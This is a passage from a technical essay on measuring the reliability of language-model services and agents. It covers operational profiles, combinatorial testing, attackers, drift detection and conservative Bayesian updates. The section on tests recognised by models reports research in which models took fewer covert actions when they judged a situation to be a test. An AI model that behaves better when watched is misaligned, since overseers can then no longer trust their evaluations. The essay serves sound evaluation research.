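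The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents tolerate technical faults but have trouble with wording. The design of the fault test may explain part of the contrast. According to the published procedure, the program that simulates a fault also makes up to three attempts to recover, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5 per cent, of the simulated faults remain after all three. The agent therefore receives a fault on about 2.1 per cent of calls instead of 20 per cent, and a task with ten calls has an 81 per cent chance of containing none. The high ratios show that agents cope with occasional faults when the harness retries. That result is useful, but the test is milder than one in which agents receive faults on 20 per cent of calls.

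A ratio also omits the baseline accuracy. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a baseline accuracy of 60.3 per cent, an environment ratio of 0.894 and a prompt ratio of 0.872. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5 per cent and a prompt ratio of 1.000 for a much older model. Haiku is more robust by this measure, but with reworded requests it fails on about 80 per cent of tasks, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's loss from rewording equals only two of the 26 tasks, so chance could account for much of it.

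For very reliable systems, a ratio close to 1 can hide a large increase in the failure rate. If a system succeeds on 99.9 per cent of demands and its ratio is 0.99, its accuracy falls to 98.9 per cent and its failure rate rises elevenfold, from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

An assessor can weight these results by an operational profile. If 30 per cent of the airline's customers wrote in the style of the reworded requests and the rest in that of the originals, GPT-5.2's expected accuracy would be 58.0 per cent.

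### Settings in combination

Rabanser and colleagues applied their three kinds of change separately. Gupta (*ReliabilityBench*, 2026) proposes varying repetition, changes to the task and the level of faults together, and treating reliability as a surface over all three. The effect of one condition can then depend on the others.

In ARC Prize's results, for example, raising effort from low to maximum in the standard harness adds 45.2 points, and switching to the Provider Adapter at low effort adds 80.5. Making both changes gives a score of 98.6 per cent, rather than the 143.2 per cent expected if the gains were additive. A team that tested effort only in the Provider Adapter would see a difference of 0.6 points between low and maximum and might choose low effort to save time. In the standard harness, the same choice would lower the score by 45.2 points.

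Testing settings separately can also miss failures that occur only when they are combined. Suppose the letter assistant has three levels of reasoning effort and two options each for the system prompt, the conversation history, the time limit and internet access. This gives 48 configurations (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). A tester who starts with one and changes a single setting at a time covers seven. If the starting point has medium effort and no time limit, the tester will try high effort without a limit, and medium effort with a 60-second limit. Both may work well, but the tester will not try high effort with a 60-second limit, which may cut off every long reply.

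The following six configurations are enough to test every pair of options from different settings.

| Test | Effort | System prompt | History | Time limit | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Old | Full | None | Off |
| 2 | Low | New | Trimmed | 60 seconds | On |
| 3 | Medium | Old | Full | 60 seconds | On |
| 4 | Medium | New | Trimmed | None | Off |
| 5 | High | Old | Trimmed | None | On |
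| 6 | High | New | Full | 60 seconds | Off |

Test 6 catches the cut-off replies, but the six tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular options are combined. For example, a high-effort reply might finish within the 60-second limit when the assistant can see its full history, but not when a trimmed history forces it to repeat earlier work. None of the six tests combines high effort, the 60-second limit and a trimmed history. There are 104 possible combinations of three options, and six tests can cover at most 60 of them.

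Each configuration also needs enough demands to reveal a failure. If a bad combination fails on 1 per cent of letters, the tester needs 299 letters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. That makes 1,794 tests for the six configurations and 14,352 for all 48.

The list of settings has to include changes that seem unrelated. While Anthropic was looking for the bug that erased Claude's reasoning, a separate change to how the program displayed that reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff could test a version meant for the public and still not see what users saw. Anthropic also found that its word limits, combined with other prompt changes, had harmed coding. It now plans to test every prompt change on each model and to remove lines one at a time to measure their effects. Removing single lines can miss two that do harm only together, so the team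 should also compare the complete new prompt with the complete old one.

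## When use is not a fixed distribution

Testing every relevant combination of settings still gives the wrong failure rate if real demands differ from test demands in a way the profile cannot describe. Analysts who use an operational profile assume that demands come from a stable distribution, that this distribution does not depend on how the system behaves, and that the system treats a test demand as it would treat the same demand in use. They can often deal with ordinary drift in the data by measuring it and reweighting old results. They have more difficulty when someone picks inputs because they cause failures, when users change their requests in response to the answers, or when a model behaves differently because a request looks like a test.

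### An attacker needs only one failing input

Suppose an unusual arrangement of text in a letter makes the letter assistant include another client's details in its reply, and one ordinary letter in a million contains that arrangement by accident. A group of clinics that handles 10,000 letters a month would expect the failure about once in eight years. A test on 2,995 random letters would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a letter. But someone who knows the arrangement can put it in every letter they send and cause the failure almost every time. Adding a hundred such letters to a month's 10,000 ordinary ones would raise the failure rate from 0.0001 per cent to about 1 per cent, although the software and the inputs it fails on have not changed.

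A rare failure may also be easy for an attacker to find. Suppose a failure occurs only when a letter has 20 particular features, each of which appears in half of all letters, independently of the others. All 20 occur together in one letter in 1,048,576, so an attacker guessing at random would need about a million attempts. If the replies show whether each change brings the letter closer to causing the failure, the attacker can adjust one feature at a time and succeed in about 20 attempts.

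One response is to count attackers as another group of users and estimate their share of the traffic from logs. This works for crude attacks that arrive at a steady rate, but not against attackers who adapt. Once the operator blocks one attack, they look for another, and the logs then describe attacks that no longer work. Zhao therefore separates reliability claims, which cover a stated population of users, from security claims, which need their own threat model, adversarial tests and worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning. Counting harmful outputs as failures can contribute evidence to a security argument but cannot replace it.

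Pan and colleagues recommend tests that apply adversarial conditions, such as planted instructions, corrupted memory and tools the agent has no permission to use. The tests are meant to show how performance degrades and whether the system detects, contains and recovers from the failure. This is compatible with Zhao's position as long as nobody treats the failure rate in these tests as a forecast of how often users will see failures.

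### Effort instead of time

Engineers usually express reliability over a period or a number of demands. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues argued that time is rarely the right measure for deliberate attacks, since a system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort, which includes money, hours, skill, experience and work done away from the system, such as practising on a copy. An assessor could then state the mean effort needed for the next breach, or the probability that the system withstands an attack of a given size.

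For example, suppose the effort needed to breach a system follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 hours of skilled work. The system then has an 82 per cent chance of withstanding an eight-hour attack (e^(−8/40)). To calculate the chance of a year without a breach, the owner also has to know how much effort attackers will put in. If they put in ten hours a month, the chance is e^(−120/40), or 5 per cent. Littlewood and colleagues concentrate on the relation between effort and breaches because resistance to a given effort is closer to being a property of the system, while the amount of effort depends on who wants to get in.

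The 1993 paper calls its proposal somewhat tentative. A bribe succeeds or fails at once, so its size has no natural counterpart in time. The paper also recommends starting with systems that have modest security requirements, because researchers would need to observe enough breaches to study them. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in collecting such data. Later, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche modelled a large real system as a graph of privileges and vulnerabilities and computed how hard it would be for an attacker to defeat its security objectives.

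Something similar exists for language models. Pan and colleagues cite a study that used survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to measure how many turns a model under adversarial pressure from a user lasted before its first inconsistent answer. The study found that abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the risk of inconsistency. The number of turns is a crude measure of effort, but assessors can count it.

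Any effort measure is limited because attackers share what they learn. Once someone publishes a working attack, the next person needs minutes instead of 40 hours. The effort figure is therefore most useful for the first attack of a given kind, and the owner has to estimate it again after each disclosure.

### Attacks on a dependency

An attacker can change the software a system depends on instead of the requests it receives. The attacker then does the work before the system is in use, and Littlewood and colleagues note that triggering such a hidden fault later may take almost no effort.

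In December 2022, the maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, disclosed a compromise of this type. An attacker had uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. PyTorch hosted a genuine dependency with the same name on its own server, but the installer gave priority to the public index. Anyone who used that installer on Linux between 25 and 30 December to get PyTorch's nightly build, a daily test version, could therefore have received the attacker's package. The malicious package collected information about the machine, including SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and sent it to the attacker. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

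A perfect operational profile would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on what anyone asked a model to do. An oracle that checks only a model's answers would also have recorded no failure while the package was copying files. Operators can reduce the risk by pinning each package to a cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that the installer rejects a substitute with the same name, but this does not help if the pinned file was already malicious. A long run of successful tests is weak evidence that a package is safe, because a hidden fault may stay inactive until a particular trigger occurs.

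### Users who respond to the answers

Most users do not want to cause failures, but they react to them. Receptionists who find that the letter assistant misreads scans may start typing out the difficult ones. If the developer then improves how the assistant reads scans, the receptionists may go back to sending them.

Suppose the assistant fails on 1 per cent of typed letters and 5 per cent of scans, and the share of scans each month equals 60 per cent minus ten times the previous month's overall failure rate. Use settles with scans at 35.7 per cent of letters and an overall failure rate of 2.43 per cent. The developer then cuts the failure rate on scans to 3 per cent. Using the old profile, the analyst predicts an overall rate of 1.71 per cent. But staff respond by sending more scans, which rise to 41.7 per cent of letters, and the overall rate settles at 1.83 per cent. The change in use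 cancels about a sixth of the predicted gain.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is still the best choice for the data its use produces. They prove that repeated retraining converges to such a model when the data respond only mildly to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. The letter example settles for a similar reason. Before the improvement, a disturbance to the failure rate causes an opposite disturbance 0.4 times as large the next month. If staff reacted five times as strongly, each swing would at first be twice as large as the one before.

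An operational profile is still meaningful in this case, but it depends partly on the version being assessed. Logs from the old version give a first guess at how people will use the new one. A pilot of the new version gives better evidence if it lasts long enough for people to change their habits.

The order of requests can also affect reliability. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, give the example of a coding assistant whose tasks are 70 per cent writing code and 30 per cent debugging. A profile records those shares but not that debugging tends to follow writing. If debugging is harder and depends on how well the earlier work went, a reliability estimate based on the profile alone may be too high.

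### A whole task as one demand

An agent affects its own later conditions more directly than a chatbot does. Suppose an agent has to move a clinic's letters into a new archive. If it sets up the wrong folders at the start, it will misfile letters at every later step, even if it would have filed them correctly had the folders been right.

Suppose that a task has ten steps, that each step has a 1 per cent chance of being the first mistake, and that every step after a mistake also fails. About 90.4 per cent of tasks then succeed, and 5.3 per cent of all steps fail. An analyst who treated the steps as independent demands with that failure rate would predict that only 58 per cent of tasks succeed. Some agents, however, notice a mistake and repair it, so a task can succeed even though one of its steps failed.

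The simplest solution is to count the whole task as one demand. The assessor then needs only a sample of tasks and a verdict on each, not a model of how the steps affect one another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allow this in their HIP-LLM paper, where an "input" can mean the full sequence of interactions within a task, or everything since the last restart. Zhao says the unit for an agent may have to be a complete mission, with a stated rule for what the operator resets afterwards. The profile then has to cover the conditions in which missions begin and unfold, including which tools are available, what the agent is allowed to do and when people intervene. The verdict has to cover side effects as well as the final answer.

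Whole tasks take a long time to test. If each takes two hours, the 2,995 successes needed to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 take about 6,000 hours of running time. Developers also learn little about where a task went wrong from a single pass or fail, so they should record its steps for debugging. If one task leaves behind changes that affect the next, such as a wrong entry in a shared calendar, the tasks are not independent. The assessor must then reset the environment between tests or treat a period longer than one task as the unit of testing.

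### Hidden Markov models

An assessor can also model the dependence directly. A hidden Markov model assumes that a session is in one of a few unobservable states. The chance of success depends on the state, and after each task the session stays in that state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. The assessor infers the states from the sequence of successes and failures.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues used the same four test sets as the HIP-LLM experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They ran all the coding questions in one continuous conversation and all the reading questions in another. To choose the number of states, they fitted models to the first 70 per cent of each sequence and compared how well each predicted the rest. A single state, which is equivalent to independence, was best for Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reading. They used three states for Claude's reading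 and GPT-5.2's coding.

The table shows the three states for Claude's reading questions. The last two columns follow from the published success rates and transition probabilities.

| State | Success rate | Chance of staying for the next task | Average stay | Chance of ten successes in a row from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 97.8% | 45 tasks | 50% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 93.9% | 16 tasks | 0.2% |
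| 3 | 66.0% | 95.2% | 21 tasks | 4% |

If real sessions have such states, the average failure rate is a poor guide for someone partway through a session. An operator who saw several failures in a row could infer that the session was probably in a bad state and start a new one. The model is also meant to widen the interval when failures are correlated.

However, the evidence that these sessions had three states is weak. The three-state model assigned the held-out answers for Claude's reading only about 1.24 times the probability that the one-state model did. In the long run, the published transition probabilities would put the session in the second state nearly a quarter of the time, giving an overall success rate of about 69 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the estimated reliability of 89 per cent.

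The researchers also shuffled Claude's results, which should remove any dependence on order. If dependence had caused the wide interval, shuffling should have narrowed it, but the interval grew slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. In a simulation with independent results, the three-state model's interval was 0.146 wide, compared with 0.026 for HIP-LLM. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from the model's additional unknowns. When the researchers simulated sessions with persistent states, the hidden Markov model did predict later results clearly better than HIP-LLM, so the method can detect strong dependence.

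The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and built its sessions from test sets instead of real conversations. Their model also assumes that the choice of the next task does not depend on the hidden state. It can therefore represent a conversation that goes wrong, but not a user who responds by giving up on hard questions. For an assessor who doubts that results are independent but has too little data to fit such a model, the researchers point to conservative methods whose bounds remain valid when results are dependent.

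### When a model recognises a test

Test results can mislead even when the tester draws demands from real use in exactly the right proportions, if something about the test reveals that it is a test. In the earlier notation F(x, s, c), whether the software appears to be under test is one of the conditions c. This condition has one value during testing and another in service, so no amount of testing shows what happens in service. Conventional software can have the same problem. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce their pollution only during the test.

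A language model can learn to recognize tests without being programmed to, because tests tend to have tidy wording, invented names and convenient files. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best models did much better than chance, but not as well as people.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that their models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. The study concerned deliberate misbehaviour, so it does not show that ordinary errors, such as a misread date, also become rarer in tests.

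The effect on a reliability claim depends on how often the model recognises tests and which demands it recognises. Suppose a model recognises half of the 2,995 tests, never fails on those, and is no more likely to recognise hard demands than easy ones. Only about 1,500 tests then provide evidence about use, and the bound on the failure rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. If every test of one operation, such as deleting a client's record, looks artificial, the assessor has in effect not tested that operation. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since a model might refuse a harmless request because it resembles a trap.

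A partial answer is to build tests from real use. The tester takes a past conversation, removes personal details, and lets the new model write the next reply. In December 2025, OpenAI described tests built this way from ChatGPT conversations and reported that its models seldom treated them as tests. Because the requests are real, their wording doesn't distinguish them from ordinary traffic.

Replaying past conversations with a new model works best for testing a single reply. In a longer test, the user's next message was a response to the old model's answer and may make no sense after the new one. Agents are even harder to test this way, because replaying a task could repeat a real action, such as paying an invoice that has already been paid. The tester has to simulate the payment system instead, and any flaw in the simulation may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Past conversations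 also leave out tasks that people won't try until the new model can do them.

### Whether the classical definition applies to agents

The classical definition of reliability needs an agreed meaning of failure, a distribution of demands and stated operating conditions. In an appendix to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents currently lack all three. An agent may reach the right result by unsafe means, or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule. It may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list, so there is no fixed distribution over which to average a failure rate. Its behaviour is partly random, and changes in the surrounding software, data and users alter the conditions it can handle.

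They offer their measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as a working substitute, not a new definition. Researchers can compute these measures now, while the formal theory develops. They note that software reliability began with counting defects and estimating failure rates, and that engineers only later organised these into formal models. They also accept that safety standards will eventually need proper definitions of failure, exposure and operating conditions for agents.

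Zhao argues that a language model is still software, so the old concepts keep their meaning and only the modelling gets harder. Pan and colleagues likewise think engineers can begin with established reliability engineering for agents, without a new statistical method. They would count unauthorised actions and unsound reasoning as failures, and measure exposure in task-hours or tool calls.

Some objections to the classical definition are weaker than they look. If a failure is ambiguous because nobody has written down the requirements, the solution is to write them down. The definition can also handle an agent that behaves randomly, because the formula for the failure probability already allows F to lie between 0 and 1. And an assessor doesn't have to list every possible web page. A random sample of 2,995 tasks from an agent's actual work supports a claim about that work even if nobody could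 have listed the tasks in advance.

The objection is much stronger for an agent that has no history of use, or whose use is changing quickly. The definition is still clear, but there is no evidence from which to estimate a figure, because nobody can draw a random sample from next year's tasks. Zhao concedes much of this by describing a full reliability framework for agents as further research.

Self-driving car companies collect such evidence, as Pan and colleagues show. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements of its self-driving cars in California, while Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars drove many more miles, so their rate was lower, at 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles compared with 0.593 for Zoox. Registries of agent failures contain similar counts but no equivalent of the miles, because nobody has recorded how much work the agents did. Engineers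 can use these registries to learn what goes wrong, but not to calculate a failure rate.

The alternative measures don't make up for the missing profile. A robustness ratio averaged over the 165 questions in GAIA gives each question equal weight, which is itself a choice of profile. The overall score that Rabanser and colleagues compute is an equal-weight average of consistency, predictability and robustness. A buyer can't use it to estimate how many of the next thousand tasks will fail. It is more useful for showing developers where an agent is weak and for comparing agents on the same tasks.

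The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about which work should come first. Rabanser and colleagues say they differ from a purely formal approach on the order of the work, not its direction. They and Zhao still disagree about what to tell a buyer in the meantime. Rabanser and colleagues would give a profile of measured behaviour, while Zhao would give a bounded claim for specified users or, if the data do not support one, say so.

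### Sets of profiles and worst-case bounds

An assessor who cannot justify a single profile may be able to justify a set of them. Suppose scans never make up more than 46 per cent of the letters. The assistant fails on 1 per cent of typed letters and 3 per cent of scans after the improvement described above, so its overall failure rate is at most 0.54 × 0.01 + 0.46 × 0.03, or about 1.9 per cent. The developer can state this bound before release, without predicting how the receptionists will react.

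If the next demand fails with probability at most p_max whatever the history, the probability of n demands without a failure is at least (1 − p_max)ⁿ. This bound holds even if users choose each request in response to everything that has happened so far, so demands don't have to be independent or come from a stable distribution. But each class of demand must keep the same failure rate whatever came before, so the bound doesn't cover a conversation that degrades as it gets longer, unless the assessor uses the failure rate from the worst state.

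If an attacker can send any input, the set of possible profiles becomes too large to be useful. If even one failing input exists, the set includes a profile consisting entirely of that input, so the worst-case failure probability is 1. It would be unwise to assume that a large language model has no failing inputs.

The operator can instead limit what a failure can do. If the letter assistant can access only the current client's record, it cannot reveal another client's details, however the letter is worded, provided the access control works and nothing from earlier letters remains in memory. Pan and colleagues recommend an independent check, which the agent cannot disable or alter, on every tool call, credential request and outside message. Such a check can be a small conventional program, which engineers may be able to verify for all inputs rather than a sample. An attacker may still get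 the assistant to write a bad reply, so the guarantee covers the confidentiality of other clients' records but not the quality of the service.

Limits of this kind also help when a model may recognise tests, because they do not depend on how it behaved during testing. But they work only for harms that someone can specify in advance and a program can block. An access rule cannot, for example, stop the assistant from giving a patient the wrong appointment date. If the model might get dates right more often in tests than in service, the claim about dates has no support until the assessor checks replies from real use.

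## When a reliability claim expires

Even a reliability claim based on replies from real use eventually expires. Its evidence applies only to one assessed version, one operational profile and one oracle, and changing each of these invalidates a different part of the evidence.

When the users change, it is often enough to reweight the old results. When the version changes, the system needs new tests or an argument that the old results still apply. When the oracle (the standard for judging replies) changes, the old replies are still valid but have to be scored again. For example, if an insurer decides that a refusal letter without the appeal deadline counts as a failure, it can rescore the old replies without rerunning the assistant, provided it saved them as well as the totals.

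A new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the assistant fails on 2 per cent of letters. A judge that catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the good replies gives a measured failure rate of 2.3 per cent. Its replacement catches 95 per cent of the failures but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good replies, which gives 3.9 per cent. The operator can find the cause of the increase by running both judges on the same saved replies.

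### One name, several versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that a hosted model could change a great deal within months. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about what random guessing would score on a balanced set. They attribute part of the fall to the June version's weaker response to prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task, so a customer could not have predicted from the version dates whether accuracy would rise or fall.

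Those models are long obsolete, but services still change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can switch such a name to a new version without telling users.

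*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) covers many more services. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, for more than four months. Every hour, they requested a single token from each endpoint and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the candidate tokens. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, from seven of the ten providers. If they tracked every endpoint for four months, the rate is about 0.6 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

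Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because the weights are public. However, the host can still change the number format or the serving software. The count does not show that open-weight services change more often than others, since most of the 189 endpoints may have served such models. A shift in token probabilities does not necessarily mean that the answers got worse.

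*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software libraries, whose users choose when to adopt a new version. It proposes that companies that build on a hosted model test its updates themselves.

### A claim about billing disputes

Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a reliability claim that includes its limits. A language model answers customers' billing questions using the company's policy documents and a summary of the customer's account. It can recommend passing a case to staff but cannot change an account. Each conversation about a billing dispute counts as one demand. A serious failure is materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is resolved. The company will accept the service only if the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5 per cent.

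In the example, the estimate is 1.8 per cent but the bound is 2.9 per cent, so the evidence does not support the claim. Twelve serious failures in 667 independent conversations would give about these figures, but are also compatible with a true failure rate of little more than 1 per cent, so the evidence does not refute the claim either. In a test of that size, nine or fewer failures would have supported the claim, and about 25 would have refuted it at the same level of confidence.

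If the service really fails in 1.8 per cent of conversations, a larger test of 1,450 conversations has slightly better than an even chance of bringing the bound below 2.5 per cent. The company should plan this as a new test instead of extending the old one.

The assessment record has to contain enough for somebody else to reconstruct the claim and recognise when it no longer applies. The first two columns below follow Zhao's example.

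| Part of the record | Entry for the billing service | Change that reopens the claim | What the assessor can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | The customers, what they ask and how they word it, with a date | A new group of customers or a new tariff | Results for each class, after reweighting |
| Assessed version | Model, system prompt, decoding, retrieval, filters, permissions, routing | A change to any of these | Whatever an argument can carry over |
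| Demand | One conversation, with rules for scoring escalation, abandonment and the length limit | A new rule about where a conversation ends | Saved conversations |
| Oracle | Severity scale, cases checked by experts, version of the judge | A new scale or judge | Saved conversations, after rescoring |
| Dependence | What the service forgets between conversations, and which ones share a customer or an incident | A new reset rule, or an incident that touches many conversations | Results, sometimes with a wider interval |
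| Requirement | Upper bound below 2.5 per cent | A stricter limit | All the results |

The record also needs a review date, in case a change goes unnoticed. Zhao wants the record to define which changes are material but does not say how large they must be. For changes in the profile, the company can calculate a threshold from the margin in the test result. If a later test gave a bound of 2.1 per cent, the service would have 0.4 percentage points to spare. If failure rates in the easiest and hardest kinds of dispute differed by at most five points, at least 8 per cent of use would have to shift between kinds of dispute to use up that margin. The company could then record 8 per cent as the threshold for a material change. It cannot do the same for a new model, because nobody has measured the new model's failure rates.

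### How much evidence survives an update

An assessor who discards all old evidence after every update may never finish testing a service that changes often, but keeping all of it assumes that the update did no harm. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) work out how to make partial use of the old evidence when a new system takes over the same job under the same conditions of use.

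The argument has three premises. The assessor knows something about the old system's probability of failure on demand, and has a stated degree of confidence that the new system's probability is no higher. The new system has also handled a number of independent demands from the operational profile without a failure. Many different priors fit these premises, and the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, takes the worst result across all of them.

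In the simplest case, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, which is known to fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If the new system is worse, nothing in these premises limits how much worse, so it could fail on every demand. Before any tests, its worst-case expected failure probability is therefore 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10 per cent, which is about a hundred times the old system's.

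Passing a few tests removes most of this pessimism, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. Littlewood and colleagues also consider an assessor who is only 99 per cent sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. For this assessor, ten successes reduce the worst-case figure from 11.1 to 0.5 per cent, and 1,000 successes reduce it to 0.104 per cent. No number of successes can bring it below 0.1 per cent, because the premises allow the old system to have been exactly at the limit and the new one to be exactly as good.

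An assessor with a long record of the old system may be able to state a full distribution for its failure probability. Even though the new system is probably better, it is a mistake to assume that using this distribution as its prior gives a cautious result, as the table shows. The old system's distribution (Beta with parameters 0.9 and 900) has an average of about 1,000 failures per million demands. The entries are expected failures per million demands for the new system. The second column is calculated with the ordinary updating formula, and the other two are worst cases from the paper.

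| Successes in testing | Old distribution reused as the prior | Certain that the new system is no worse | 90 per cent confident that it is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

After 100,000 successes, reusing the old system's distribution for the new one gives a chance of failure about a third of the worst-case figure if the new system is certain to be no worse than the old, and less than a tenth of the worst-case figure if confidence in that is 90 per cent. The old distribution gives some weight to very unreliable systems, which testing soon rules out. But if the old system was very unreliable, the new one may be only moderately better, and the reused distribution omits this possibility, which is harder to rule out by testing. With 90 per cent confidence, the worst-case figure can never fall below 86 per million,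 however many successes are observed.

Weak confidence in an update may therefore add little to direct testing. Under the standard zero-failure rule, about 40,000 successes are enough to claim with 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 114 per million, without any evidence from the old system. The conservative method needs 100,000 successes to reach 114 per million, though the comparison is rough because its figure is an average rather than a confidence bound.

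The lower limit disappears if the assessor can argue that the old system may have had no faults. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with a 50 per cent chance that the old system was faultless and 90 per cent confidence in the replacement. After 10,000 successes, the worst-case figure falls to 37 per million. An engineer might make that argument about a small shutdown program, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

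The degree of confidence is the hardest premise to justify. Littlewood and colleagues know of no real case in which an assessor has put a number on it, and their own figures are only illustrative. An operator of a language-model service could start from its own history. If 18 of the last 20 updates left the failure rate on its tests no higher, 90 per cent would be a reasonable first guess. A provider's announcement that a new model is better overall justifies much less confidence, because the average may hide worse performance on the operator's tasks.

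*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failure. This probability is closer to what a user wants to know than an average failure rate is.

### Arguments from long safe use

Manufacturers often want to use a system's years of good service as evidence for a new installation. Engineers call such a system "proven in use". Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508 accepts this evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They think it reasonable to object that the rule is too strict. After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict, but it is still relevant because small changes rarely cut reliability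 drastically. It is hard to say how much less relevant it has become.

Other rules require a comparison instead. Littlewood and colleagues mention two examples. French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before, and American regulators have a simplified route for approving a medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. These rules allow more evidence to carry over, but the manufacturer must still show equivalence, which is often hard for software.

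Ariane 5 is an obvious justification for the strict rule, since it reused practically the same software under different conditions. The mathematics of replacing a system also applies to moving an unchanged system to a setting believed to be no more demanding, and Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5's reused inertial unit as a case where that belief was wrong.

The argument is much stronger when the assessor can say why the new setting is easier. Salako and colleagues consider a test environment that keeps the failure rate of each type of demand unchanged but makes the failure-prone types more common than they are in use. The overall failure rate in use then cannot exceed the rate in the test. In the letter example, scans make up 46 per cent of the insurers' requests and about 23 per cent of the clinics', so a good record at the insurers supports a claim about the clinics, but not the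 reverse. Both conclusions assume that the clinics' scans are as hard to read as the insurers'.

Adding an independent safeguard to an existing system can also justify applying the old system's evidence to the new one, since the new system should fail dangerously only where the old one did. Salako and colleagues still allow for a small chance that the safeguard does harm. A filter on the letter assistant, for example, might stop bad replies but also block good ones, which the clinics would count as failures.

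### Monitoring for change

An operator can detect a change in the profile by sorting each week's requests into the classes used in the assessment and calculating what share of use has moved between classes. This takes little work because nobody has to judge the answers. Pan and colleagues also suggest watching for changes in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent inputs inside a model. Such changes may reveal a new kind of request that no existing class covers.

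A service can change even when the mix of requests stays the same, so the operator can check it by sending a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this with ordinary-language prompts and measures the distance between the distributions of outputs at different times. Comparing distributions is better than looking for changed answers, because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave a different answer when asked again at rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. At those rates, an alarm triggered by any changed answer among 1,000 prompts would sound at nearly every check.

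Tracking token probabilities is cheaper still, at $0.14 a year according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. It works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises earlier drift studies for not stating how small a change they could detect. Without that figure, an operator whose monitor detects no change doesn't know how large a change it could have missed.

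Neither kind of monitor measures failures. Measuring them requires people or a checked judge to score a random sample of real conversations. Suppose the billing service normally fails in 1.8 per cent of conversations and the company scores 500 a week, so it expects nine failures. If it raises an alarm at 16, it has about a 70 per cent chance of detecting a doubled failure rate in the first week, and it gets a false alarm about once a year. Checking more often without a stricter threshold makes false alarms common. A daily test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 18 of them a year on an unchanged service. Zhao says that continuous monitoring needs rules that account for repeated decisions.

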